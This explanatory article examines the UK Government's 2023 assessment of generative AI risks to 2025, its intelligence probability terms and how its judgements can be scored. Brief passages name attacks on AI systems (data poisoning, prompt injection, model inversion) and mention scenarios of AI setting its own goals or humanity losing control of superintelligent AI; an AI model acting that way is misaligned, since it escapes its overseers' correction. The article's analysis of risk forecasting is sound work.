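# The UK intelligence assessment of generative AI risks to 2025: its judgements and how they held up

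## What is the assessment, and who stood behind it?

The UK Government published *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, a short assessment, in October 2023, a week before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety. It covers the harm that people might do with generative AI (systems that create new content such as text, images, audio or video) and the harm that might come from relying on it, in the period to 2025. It draws on intelligence assessments and uses the standard probability terms of British intelligence analysts for many of its judgements. Those terms stand for ranges of percentages, so readers can now check the judgements against events.

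### The release of October 2023

The UK Government issued the assessment as Annex B to a longer discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, which describes what the most advanced models could do in 2023, how they might improve and what risks they carried. The other annex, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), came from the Government Office for Science, which advises the prime minister and cabinet. Its staff consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 and wrote five scenarios for the world in 2030. Annex B is much shorter than the other two papers and looks ahead only to 2025.

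Sources differ on whether the assessment was released on 25 or 26 October 2023. The publication page gives 25 October. The UK Government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, has the same date on its page, but its text gives the publication date as "today (Thursday 26 October)". Prime Minister Rishi Sunak spoke about AI at the Royal Society in London that Thursday. The summit followed at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

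Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, called the papers "a stark warning". He spoke of chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse, as well as the remote possibility that humanity could lose control of a superintelligent AI. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and said Britain would not rush to regulate.

The possibility that future AI could threaten human existence drew many of the headlines, but it is not in the assessment. It appears in the main paper and in Annex A, where the Government Office for Science found too little evidence to rule it out, though many experts thought it highly unlikely. Annex B, the assessment itself, covers nearer and more ordinary risks. It mentions artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work) only once, to note that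 experts disagreed on whether generative AI was a step towards it. In the BBC's *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns*, Rachel Coldicutt, an expert on the social impact of technology, thought the summit gave too much weight to future risk, but that the government's papers as a group helped calm the more futuristic fears.

### The technology

The best-known generative AI systems of 2023 were large language models, which developers train on large volumes of text, typically from the internet. The UK Government's main paper describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the model works through millions or billions of documents, predicting each next word. Its predictions are random at first and improve as it corrects for its errors, until it is far better than a person at guessing the next word of a randomly chosen document. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on carefully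 selected data, to suit it to particular tasks or to make it behave as they and its users want. Pre-training uses most of the computing power. At the time, the whole process cost tens of millions of pounds for a leading model, and the government expected this to rise to hundreds of millions or even billions.

The government used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In October 2023 these were mainly the language models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Because the term covers different models over time, a judgement about how other models would compare with the frontier "by 2025" refers to the leading models of 2025, not those of 2023.

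The categories of large language model, generative AI and frontier AI overlap but are not identical. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024) points out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, arguably belongs to all three. DALL·E 3, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, is generative AI, but the main paper excludes it as too narrow to count as frontier AI. The assessment covers such tools, since much of its material on fake images and cloned voices concerns programs that may produce only pictures or sound.

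### Definitions and scope

The PDF has six numbered pages, with ten numbered paragraphs between a summary and a conclusion. A box near the start defines the main terms. "Safety and security" means "the protection, wellbeing and autonomy of civil society and the population". A risk is a situation involving exposure to detrimental impacts, and a threat is "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". A hospital that acts on a chatbot's invented answer, for example, faces a risk but not a threat, because nobody intends harm. The drafters did not apply these definitions strictly. In paragraph 5 they wrote that generative AI lets anyone pose a threat "through malicious use, misuse or mishap", although a mishap involves no intent.

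The assessment excluded military uses of generative AI, and stated this twice. It covered only the "key risks" over a short period, citing the rapid pace of progress, the lack of agreement on how to measure AI models, and a range of capabilities so wide that the technology's implications were hard to assess.

The assessment also omits hostile states, a gap the drafters did not announce. The part on threat actors covers criminals, terrorists, organised groups, political activists and people acting alone, which leaves the assessment thin on the actors with the most money and skill. This is odd for a paper with intelligence sources. The military exclusion does not really account for it, because a foreign government that hacks a company or meddles in an election is not using AI militarily in the ordinary sense. Perhaps the drafters left such material out because the document was public.

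### The three domains and the six risks

The drafters sorted the risks into "at least three overlapping domains". They judged digital risks, such as cybercrime and hacking, to be the most likely and the most damaging through 2025, but said generative AI would also improve digital defences. They expected risks to political systems and societies, such as the manipulation and deception of populations, to become as significant as the digital ones. Physical risks, they judged, would likely rise as organisations built generative AI into physical systems, including critical infrastructure.

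Paragraph 10 lists the six "most significant risks that could manifest by 2025". The first is faster, more effective and larger cyber-attacks, through phishing messages tailored to their victims or by replicating malware. The second, increased digital vulnerabilities, concerns attacks on AI systems themselves. An attacker might corrupt the data a model learns from (data poisoning), hijack its output with planted instructions (prompt injection), extract sensitive training data from it (model inversion), make it misclassify inputs (perturbation), or attack the computing power it runs on.

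Two of the six are about information. Under erosion of trust, the drafters described a public sphere polluted by lifelike bots and deepfakes, with effects on even financial markets and the criminal justice system. They thought watermarks and similar ways of marking authentic content were unreliable at the time. Under political and societal influence, they noted that generative AI tools had already proved able to persuade people on political issues and could increase the scale and frequency of disinformation. The two categories overlap, since personalised disinformation could fall under either.

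The fifth risk, insecure use and misuse, comes largely from accident and poor practice. It covers data leaks, biased systems, human decisions based on false model output, and dependence on a few opaque suppliers. The sixth is weapon instruction. Generative AI could help violent non-state actors assemble knowledge for physical attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. AI companies were building safeguards of varying effectiveness, and an attacker would still need components, equipment and practical know-how that written instructions do not convey.

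The list of six named risks omits fraud, voice cloning and child sexual abuse images, although the summary includes fraud and abuse images among the digital risks most likely to materialise. The main judgements on all three come earlier, in the paragraph on criminals, and those on terrorism have their own paragraph. The conclusion also contains a warning that poor understanding of the technology could cause disproportionate public anxiety and lead the country to miss some of the technology's benefits.

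### Who wrote it?

The assessment names no author, department or office. The only clue in the text to who compiled it is a line listing its sources as "existing and novel research, intelligence assessments, expert insights and open source". That line shows that the assessment drew on intelligence material, but not whether intelligence analysts compiled it.

Sunak went further, telling the Royal Society that the government had taken the "highly unusual step" of publishing its analysis, "including an assessment by the UK intelligence communities". This is the best evidence there is of intelligence authorship, because his own government had just released the document and he was in a position to know, but speeches are written for effect. The UK Government's press release is more guarded. It describes Annex B as a report "drawing on sources including intelligence assessments" and attributes it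 to no one, though it credits Annex A to the Government Office for Science.

Newspapers confused the two annexes. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics or* (2023) attributes the judgements about terrorism and crime by 2025 to "the official report by the Government Office for Science", as does its shorter item, *Rishi Sunak delivers speech on AI*. Stickings (2023), in *Rishi Sunak seeks 'peace of mind' about AI dangers*, moved from the science office's paper to the 2025 risks as though both came from one report. Both outlets also wrote that the science office had used UK intelligence, but the office described its work as expert consultation and desk research. The BBC kept the papers apart and reported that the one on generative AI rested in part on declassified information from the intelligence agencies. The confusion is understandable because three papers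 on overlapping subjects came out at once, but no official document attributes Annex B to the Government Office for Science.

The probability terms are too widely used to show who wrote the assessment. They belong to a scale owned by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), an office that sets standards for more than 1,700 intelligence analysts across government. Annex A also uses phrases such as "almost certainly" and "highly likely".

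The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which includes PHIA, fits the description. It writes assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council, and its remit includes emerging technology. It draws on a mixture of secret intelligence, open sources and outside experts much like the one in the assessment's source line. But this link is inferred from the organisation's role, and other assessment teams work in a similar way. Some of them put their names to what they publish. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for example, credited its own assessment team with a later paper on AI and the cyber threat to 2027.

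The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), a committee report that used the assessment a few months later, credits it only to "HM Government" and the main discussion paper to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The prime minister said the assessment was the work of intelligence analysts, but the documents don't identify which ones.

### Its status, and the date on the web page

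The assessment, published as Annex B, is not a statement of government policy. The publication page, headed UK Government's *Frontier AI* (2023), states that the discussion paper was meant to inform the summit and "does not represent government policy". Annex A has a similar line under its title. Annex B has no such line, so its status comes from the package it was published in. Eight outside experts, including the Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio, reviewed and commented on the main paper without endorsing it, but nothing indicates that they also reviewed Annex B.

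The web version of the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is marked "Updated 28 April 2025" beneath its title. If officials had revised the text on that date, it would be nearly worthless as a forecast, because a third of 2025 had already passed.

The assessment was not revised. The log on the UK Government's publication page lists only the original publication and an update that reads "Added AI 2030 Scenarios Report (Annex C)". The update stamp also appears on the main paper. The annex was already old when it was added. Its cover date is January 2024, and the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) confirms that the office developed the scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025.

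A log can be incomplete, so comparing the texts is a better test. Every paragraph has the same wording in the 2023 PDF and on the current web page. The web version adds only links to four figures and written descriptions of them, one of which sets out the probability scale. Early quotations also match the current page. The BBC quoted the passage on weapon instruction in October 2023, and the House of Lords committee consulted the PDF that December and cited the judgement that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025".

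## What do its probability words mean, and which judgements carry them?

The assessment called it "unlikely" that generative AI would fully automate hacking by 2025. On the probability yardstick, the seven-term scale used in British intelligence, "unlikely" means a chance of 25% to 35%. The UK Government printed the scale as the last figure in the assessment.

### The seven bands

| Term | Range |
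|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Five-point gaps separate the bands, starting at 5%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 75% and 90%, so 30 of the 100 percentage points have no term. An analyst who thinks an event has a 52% or 78% chance must round to a neighbouring band or use a vaguer expression. The scale also has four terms for chances up to 50% and three for those above, and "likely" is twice as wide as any other band.

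Defence Intelligence, which serves the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, explained in *communicating probability* (2023) that the scale has gaps between its bands "to avoid a false impression of accuracy". The gaps may not achieve this, since a band that ends at 35% has as sharp a boundary as one that ends at 40%. PHIA's own version, in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), makes the boundaries less sharp by putting "approximately" signs on most of them, so that "unlikely" runs from about 25% to about 35%. It also stops "realistic possibility" just short of 50%, which leaves no term for an exactly even chance.

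PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than the reasoning behind it. Readers can use the yardstick to see roughly what probability the analyst meant. PHIA also expects it to make analysts more disciplined, because they have to decide on a probability range before they choose a word. The terms can apply to the present and the past as well as the future, which is why the assessment could describe regulation as "highly likely failing" to anticipate developments.

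### From Kent's odds table to the British scale

The idea goes back to Sherman Kent, a cofounder of the CIA's Office of National Estimates. In March 1951 his office issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant, as Kent recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack. The official was jolted, because he and his staff had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

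He and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to fix the meanings. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but gave this up because the distinctions were too fine for either the evidence or the reader. They then started from the numbers and used only five steps. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. The lower three steps were "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). This scale had gaps too, the widest between about 12% and 20%.

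Kent kept "possible" off the scale, reserving it for things that were neither certain nor impossible but for which nobody could honestly give odds. His first rule was that writers must never modify the word. "Serious possibility" broke that rule, since it implied odds without stating them. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the exercise gave language a bogus precision. Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary, but Isaksen and McNaught, in *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, credit Kent's essay with setting the terms of debate for the next 50 years. A companion survey by his colleague Wark, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, supported part of Kent's complaint. It found general agreement on what "probable" and some of its equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other expressions.

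Defence Intelligence developed a British yardstick in the early 2000s, and the wider intelligence community now uses an updated version that changed what some of the words mean. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) reproduced the older scale, which had six bands. "Unlikely" then meant 15–20%, where it now means 25–35%. "Highly unlikely" meant less than 10%, and "realistic possibility" meant 25–50%. An official who knew only the older scale would therefore have read "unlikely", the assessment's term for the chance of fully automated hacking, as little more than half the probability the drafters meant.

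The update kept "realistic possibility", although Kent wanted to ban phrases of that kind. The British addressed his objection by assigning the phrase a number.

The UK government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* says that every member of the profession who does all-source assessment is subject to PHIA's standards and will use the yardstick. The government has not disclosed who compiled the generative AI assessment, so it is unclear whether this applied to them. But they printed the yardstick alongside their text, so it is fair to hold them to it.

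### The banded judgements

Terms from the probability yardstick appear 24 times in the assessment. Five of these repeat an earlier judgement in similar words, leaving 19 separate judgements with a probability band.

| Term | Range | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Threats or risks that nobody has anticipated will emerge |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Less sophisticated actors will find it easier to mount attacks that were once beyond them |
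| Almost certain | 95–100% | Developers will release larger and better language models |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Open-weight models will improve |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Dependence on physical supply chains will remain an impediment to using generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Generative AI will act as a "force multiplier" for safety and security risks |
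| Almost certain | 95–100% | The race to build the best models will intensify |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Global regulation is failing to anticipate future developments |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals will adopt generative AI as fast as the general population |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminal use will make many offences more frequent and sophisticated, including fraud and scams, ransomware, voice cloning and other impersonation, the theft of data and currency, and child sexual abuse images |
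| Highly likely | 80–90% | Governments will lack full insight into private-sector progress |
| Likely | 55–75% | Physical risks will rise as generative AI enters more physical systems |
| Likely | 55–75% | Political activists and lone actors, as well as organised groups, will use generative AI for their own ends |
| Likely | 55–75% | The risks will compound and influence other risks |
| Likely | 55–75% | Added risk from converging technologies will be felt after 2025 |
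| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI will speed up some converging technologies, such as quantum computing and biotechnology, to 2025 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | The pace of technological development will slow to 2025 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-weight models will be more capable than leading commercial frontier models by 2025 |

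Eleven of the 19 judgements have a probability of 80% or higher, and the drafters never used "remote chance". Some of the most confident judgements were safe predictions, such as that someone would release a larger language model and that open-weight models would keep improving. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) call for judgements that are falsifiable, as opposed to "tautological or truistic", and that contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. The drafters judged three times that something unanticipated would turn up, which is close to a truism. The judgement on supply chains was also easy to satisfy, because an obstacle is still an impediment even if some attackers overcome it.

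Only five of the 19 judgements have a date in the same clause as the probability word: the four at or below 50% and the one on risks felt after 2025. The others rely on the general timeframe that the assessment sets at the start.

The judgements at the bottom of the table are the most informative, because each names a development that might have happened and gives it a moderate chance. They are also easy to misread. "Unlikely" means roughly a three-in-ten chance of fully automated hacking within about two years, which is high for something so serious. Kent wrote in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, and that a writer who calls it "improbable" will sound more negative than intended. The drafters gave a slowdown in development a 25–35% chance, so they were only 65–75% confident that rapid progress would continue. That is a weaker claim than the surrounding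 discussion of progress outrunning expert expectations might suggest.

The assessment sometimes repeats a claim at a different strength. The summary says generative AI will almost certainly "enable" less sophisticated actors to carry out attacks previously beyond them. Paragraph 5 says it will almost certainly "continue to lower the barriers to entry" for actors who seek to carry out such attacks. The summary's claim is stronger because it requires that unskilled attackers gain a capability they lacked, not just that it become easier to acquire.

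### Statements without a band

Much of the assessment's most alarming material has no probability attached. Of the six risks the drafters called most significant, only cyber-attacks has a judgement with a probability band, and that judgement is about full automation.

| Subject | Operative wording |
|---|---|
| Faster and larger cyber intrusion | "can be used to create" |
| Novel malware made by criminals | "less likely" |
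| Attacks on AI systems themselves | "presents a new attack surface" |
| Pollution of public information by bots and deepfakes | "could lead to" |
| Synthetic media as a large share of online content by 2026 | "could comprise" |
| Loss of public trust in government | "risks eroding" |
| More, and more persuasive, disinformation | "can be used to increase" |
| Terrorist propaganda, recruitment and attack planning | "has the potential to enhance" |
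| Knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks | "can be used to assemble" |
| Falling barriers to such weapons | "could accelerate this trend" |
| Over-reliance on a few opaque suppliers | "may also result in" |
| Existing risks compared with new ones | "more likely to amplify" than create |
| Digital risks compared with others | "most likely" and highest impact |
| Speed and scale of some threats | "will increase sharply" |
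| Political risks | "will increase in likelihood" |

PHIA advises against this kind of wording in the UK government's guidance on uncertainty, which warns analysts off "terms that imply a judgement without being clear what it is" and gives the example of a sentence in which Y "might" happen if X does. PHIA's Common Analytical Standards allow other probability language but ask analysts to state and explain what it means, which the assessment does not do. The government published both documents in March 2025, 17 months after the assessment, so they do not prove that it broke a rule in force at the time. But Kent had made the same objection long before, listing "could", "may" and "might" as stand-ins for "possible" that give no indication of the odds.

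Some of these sentences are defensible. Kent noted that "could" can also be shorthand for a capability, and the claim that generative AI can assemble knowledge about weapons is partly about what the tools of 2023 were already able to do. He also thought it right to flag an important danger as merely possible when the evidence would not support odds. In 2023, the evidence on AI-assisted weapons was too thin to support a useful percentage.

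The defence is weaker for disinformation. The drafters wrote that generative AI had already proved able to persuade people on political issues and that activists would likely use it. They therefore had grounds to judge whether it would make disinformation noticeably worse by 2025, but they did not do so. Kent also warned that readers who meet too many "possibles" stop paying attention to them, and that warning applies here too.

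The comparisons are even harder to interpret. The drafters wrote that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware, but did not specify less likely than what. If they meant less likely than the growth in scams and fraud, which they had just called highly likely, any chance below about 80% would fit. If they meant that failure was more likely than success, the chance was below 50%. It is also unclear what they meant by calling generative AI "more likely" to amplify existing risks than to create new ones. In the next sentence of the summary, they wrote that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge. If those threats count as new, the chance of amplifying existing risks would have to be higher than "almost certain". The comparison makes more sense if it means that most of the added danger would take familiar forms, but that is a claim about proportions, and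 the yardstick covers only probabilities.

Plain "will" raises the opposite problem, because it probably expresses more certainty than the drafters intended. Taken literally, a threat that "will increase sharply" is more certain than one that will "almost certainly" increase. Analysts often depart from official scales. Dhami (2018) found that they used a wide variety of expressions for uncertainty, left out some of the official terms, and sometimes gave terms meanings that differed from the official ones.

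### The missing confidence ratings

PHIA expects analysts to give both a probability and an analytical confidence rating of high, moderate or low. The rating describes how sound and stable the basis for the judgement is. Two analysts might both call an event unlikely, one after studying years of good data and the other after seeing a few early experiments. The second judgement would be much more likely to change.

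Analysts choose the rating with a standard tool that covers the quality of the information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They then explain in a supporting statement where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it.

The assessment gives no confidence ratings. The nearest equivalents are general remarks, such as the one in the first paragraph that rapid progress and the lack of agreed measures made the implications hard to assess. Had it used ratings, that difficulty would probably have lowered many of them under PHIA's criteria. Readers could not tell whether the evidence for calling automated hacking "unlikely" was strong or weak, although the assessment does say, just before that judgement, that experiments in finding software vulnerabilities and evading detection were much less mature than other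 uses.

Confidence ratings might not have helped every reader. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Stated confidence mostly moved readers' probability estimates up or down, although low confidence should widen the range of probabilities a reader has in mind and high confidence should narrow it. Both experts and lay readers treated confidence as a kind of probability. A supporting sentence on the evidence, such as PHIA asks for, may be more useful than the one-word rating.

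### How readers understand the words

PHIA says its terms match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. A test with professionals partly supports this. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, showed 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a chart linking a set of people to an insurgent group. Each link had a probability term, either one of PHIA's seven or the American "roughly even chance", and the participants marked how likely each person was to belong to the group.

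The median answer fell inside the official band for five of PHIA's terms, including "unlikely" (30%), "likely" (70%) and "almost certain" (95%). The other two medians were well above their bands, at 30% for "remote chance", which means at most 5%, and 60% for "realistic possibility", which means 40–50%. A reader who took "realistic possibility" to mean 60% would have thought the drafters were saying that generative AI would probably speed up converging technologies, when they thought it slightly more likely that it would not. The participants were not native English speakers, which may account for part of the error.

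Individual answers varied widely even where the medians were good. Across the eight terms, the gap between the highest and lowest answers averaged 64 percentage points. Dhami and colleagues tried replacing the words with darker or thicker lines, but neither change reduced the spread significantly.

British analysts have not always understood probability terms as their official scale defines them. Ho and colleagues asked 27 of them to rate how well percentages from 0% to 100% could stand in for each term. Their answers agreed with the older Defence Intelligence bands only 56% of the time, compared with 79% for a scale the researchers built from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts. The present yardstick appears to be an improvement. The British analysts' average best value for "unlikely" was 28%, well outside the older band of 15–20% but inside the present one. However, their average for "almost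 certainly", the term the assessment's drafters used most, was about 89%, below the present floor of 95%.

A larger experiment tested how best to present a scale to readers, using the American one, which also has seven bands but no gaps. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia, and gave them eight sentences from published US intelligence reports. The sentences contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the full table of percentages, a third could hover over the term to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the term. Everyone gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what the report's authors had meant.

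The researchers measured the overlap between each reader's range and the official one as a share of the total span of the two. If a reader answered 1–15% for a term that officially meant 5–20%, the overlap was 10 percentage points out of 19, or about 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with official range | Best estimates inside official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
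| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of readers with the link opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. Readers understood "unlikely" worst of the four terms, and their best estimates for it varied much more than those for "likely".

Of the conditions tested, the assessment most resembles the one with the link. Its scale comes after the conclusions, and readers of the web page have to follow a link to see it in words. Most people who read "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking" in the assessment, or in a news report quoting it, probably never saw 25–35% next to it.

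The overlap measure gives low scores to narrow answers, even when they fall entirely within the correct band. Someone who answered 30–35% for a band of 20–45% would score only 20%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data with a measure that does not penalise such answers. Agreement rose in every group, but the advantage of brackets remained. They also cite an experiment that tested NATO's scale on 1,202 online participants, in which ranges alone and ranges beside words both did significantly better than words alone.

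### The case for words and the case for numbers

People who prefer words to numbers mainly argue that words are more honest, and few claim that they are clearer. An analyst who writes "63%" about a foreign leader's intentions, or about what criminals will do with a new technology, suggests a calculation that never took place. Words are also easier to produce and more natural to read, and some readers are uncomfortable with figures. Kent conceded to his "poets" that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expresses it.

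Some practitioners think even seven terms are too many. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst proposes four broad categories instead, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The analyst recalls debates over "likely" versus "very likely" that would have made no difference to the customer, and reports that only a tiny share of thousands of assessments used the official American scale. This is one person's experience, but it fits Dhami's finding that analysts do not keep to the standard terms.

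Experiments support the use of numbers. They show that people attach different meanings to the same probability word, and that publishing a scale does little to change this unless readers have the figures in front of them. Numbers are also easier to combine when several uncertain steps lead to one outcome, and they make it possible to check a forecast afterwards. Irwin and Mandel found that most participants, analysts included, considered numbers more informative than words, although the analysts were split about evenly on which format they preferred.

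The worry about false precision is a good argument against single figures but a much weaker one against ranges, because an analyst who writes "unlikely (25–35%)" is only stating the range that the yardstick already gives for that word. Ho and colleagues recommend pairing the word with a range where the evidence is too weak to justify numbers alone, and add that an analyst with better evidence could give a narrower range than the standard one. Mandel and Irwin suggest dropping the words altogether, so that analysts can set their own ranges instead of taking them from a chart.

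Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put scores out of ten beside its verbal judgements between 2004 and 2011. Its analysts resisted at first, fearing that readers would think the figures were scientific, but they got used to the scores. The official who ran the trial reported that the numbers drew more attention to the judgements.

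## Why does it stop at 2025, and when did that deadline fall?

The assessment gives three reasons for looking no further than 2025. AI was progressing fast, experts did not agree on how to measure and compare models, and the models could do so many different things that their implications were hard to assess. It does not specify the day the deadline fell, and plausible readings differ by up to a year.

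### The stated reasons

The most direct argument for a short horizon is the speed of progress. The assessment said that progress since 2020 had "greatly outpaced expert expectations". If experts had been that wrong over three years, there was little reason to trust their views on the next seven.

A shorter horizon gives disagreements about what models can do less time to grow, but it does not remove them. Without agreed measures, two analysts who test the same model in different ways can disagree about what it can do today, let alone next year. The same problem arises after the deadline, when someone has to judge whether open-weight models did become "more capable" than the leading commercial ones, and the answer may depend on the test.

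The breadth of the technology is mainly a reason to cover fewer risks, which the assessment also did. The same language model can help someone write a phishing email or understand a chemistry paper, and the obstacles to misuse are different in each case. People also keep finding new uses, which is some reason to look less far ahead. But the assessment could have dealt with breadth by covering only two or three risks and following them to 2030.

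### Probabilities to 2025 and scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) faced much the same difficulties and chose a longer horizon. Its companion annex, *Future risks of frontier AI*, lists the obstacles to monitoring AI. Two of these, the pace of development and disagreement over measurement, match the reasons in the assessment. The others were secrecy about training data, a shortage of evaluation tools, and poor understanding of the models' inner workings. GO-Science wrote scenarios because it considered quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that depends on assumptions, often draws on a narrow pool of experts, and can miss factors such as regulation, public acceptance and what people might achieve by combining several AI systems.

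GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) explains the method. Staff grouped 27 uncertainties into five: what AI can do, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. They described two extreme outcomes for each in 2030. For capability, one extreme was gradual improvement under human oversight and the other was an early form of artificial general intelligence that sets its own goals. This gave 32 possible combinations. Staff removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts then voted to help choose five varied and interesting scenarios.

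Each of the five scenarios had to be plausible, meaning only that the experts generally felt it could happen, and none has a probability. GO-Science left out new British policies and any largely benign future because it wanted officials to test their own plans against difficult conditions. It expected the real future to contain elements of all five scenarios.

This makes the scenarios almost impossible to score. One has highly autonomous open-weight systems appearing in the late 2020s and another has AI disappointing its investors, so most outcomes will resemble some part of the set. That is reasonable in a planning exercise, but events will reveal little about how well the experts understood AI. The assessment covers a much shorter period and makes judgements that are easier to prove wrong. The scenarios can help a minister test whether a policy would survive very different futures, but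 deciding which threat to fund next year requires probabilities.

The assessment could also have given probabilities for 2030, but without confidence ratings, the yardstick's fixed bands could not have shown that a judgement about 2030 was less reliable than one about the following spring.

### When was the deadline?

"To 2025" appears nine times in the body of the assessment and "by 2025" five times. Both are ambiguous. "By 2025" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, and "to 2025" can exclude or include the year itself, as "1939 to 1945" includes 1945. "Over the next 18 months", "by 2026" and "beyond 2025" appear once each.

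| Date | Months after publication | Phrase and reading |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or 26 October 2023 | 0 | Publication |
| 1 January 2025 | 14 | "By 2025" or "to 2025", if the period stops where the year begins |
| 25 or 26 April 2025 | 18 | "Over the next 18 months", counted from publication |
| 31 December 2025 | 26 | "To 2025" or "by 2025", if the period includes the year; "by 2026", if it does not include 2026 |
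| 31 December 2026 | 38 | "By 2026", if the period includes the year |
| After 2025, with no end date | – | "Beyond 2025", used of the added risk from converging technologies |

The assessment dates one judgement twice, which is the best clue to what it means by "by 2025". The summary says that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones "by 2025". Paragraph 8 makes almost the same judgement for "the next 18 months", which ended in April 2025. If the two phrases were meant to be equivalent, "by 2025" probably meant the start of the year, since April is much closer to 1 January than to 31 December.

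The fit is closer if paragraph 8 predates publication by some time. The UK Government PDF has no drafting date or cut-off date for information. However, one of its charts includes Threads, which Meta launched in July 2023, so the drafters were still working on the document that month or later. Eighteen months from mid-July 2023 is mid-January 2025.

The better evidence suggests that "to 2025" meant to the end of that year. The National Cyber Security Centre's own forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, was published on 24 January 2024. It covers "the next two years", which ended in January 2026, and uses "to 2025" for much the same period. For developments not expected until 2025 at the earliest, it uses "before 2025". It also refers once to "the next eighteen months", so its usage is not entirely consistent. Decision Marketing's *Govt paints grim picture of future as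 AI Summit looms* gave the assessment a similar horizon, saying that the harms could come "within two years", or by October 2025.

The most natural reading is therefore that "by 2025" means by 1 January 2025 and "to 2025" means to 31 December 2025. This would also explain the sentence about synthetic media "by 2026", which would otherwise fall outside the assessment's time limit, because "by 2026" and "to 2025" would end at the same moment. But the evidence is thin, and the drafters may have used the phrases interchangeably.

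The choice of date affects what the probabilities mean, because an event that could happen at any time is more likely to have happened with each extra month. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formula for this cumulative risk. If the chance in each period is *f*, and the periods are independent, the chance over *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

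If "unlikely" meant a 30% chance of fully automated hacking by 1 January 2025, the chance by 31 December 2025 would be about 48% at the same monthly rate, which is a "realistic possibility" on the yardstick. If the 30% applied to the end of 2025 instead, the chance by 1 January would be about 18%, or "highly unlikely". The ambiguity about the deadline could therefore shift the estimate by a whole band in either direction, and by more if the monthly chance rose as the technology improved.

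The 14 banded judgements without a date of their own need one before anyone can check them. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by a strategic intelligence unit. Where a forecast had no deadline, they inferred one from the time frame of the report that contained it. By that method, the 14 judgements run "to 2025". Even so, about a fifth of the unit's numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, typically because the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough.

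Later sections give a verdict for each date where the choice affects the answer.

### Are shorter forecasts more accurate?

The drafters assumed that a nearer deadline would make their judgements more reliable. Research supports this in general, but the effect varies widely by subject, and over a year or two it can be too small to detect.

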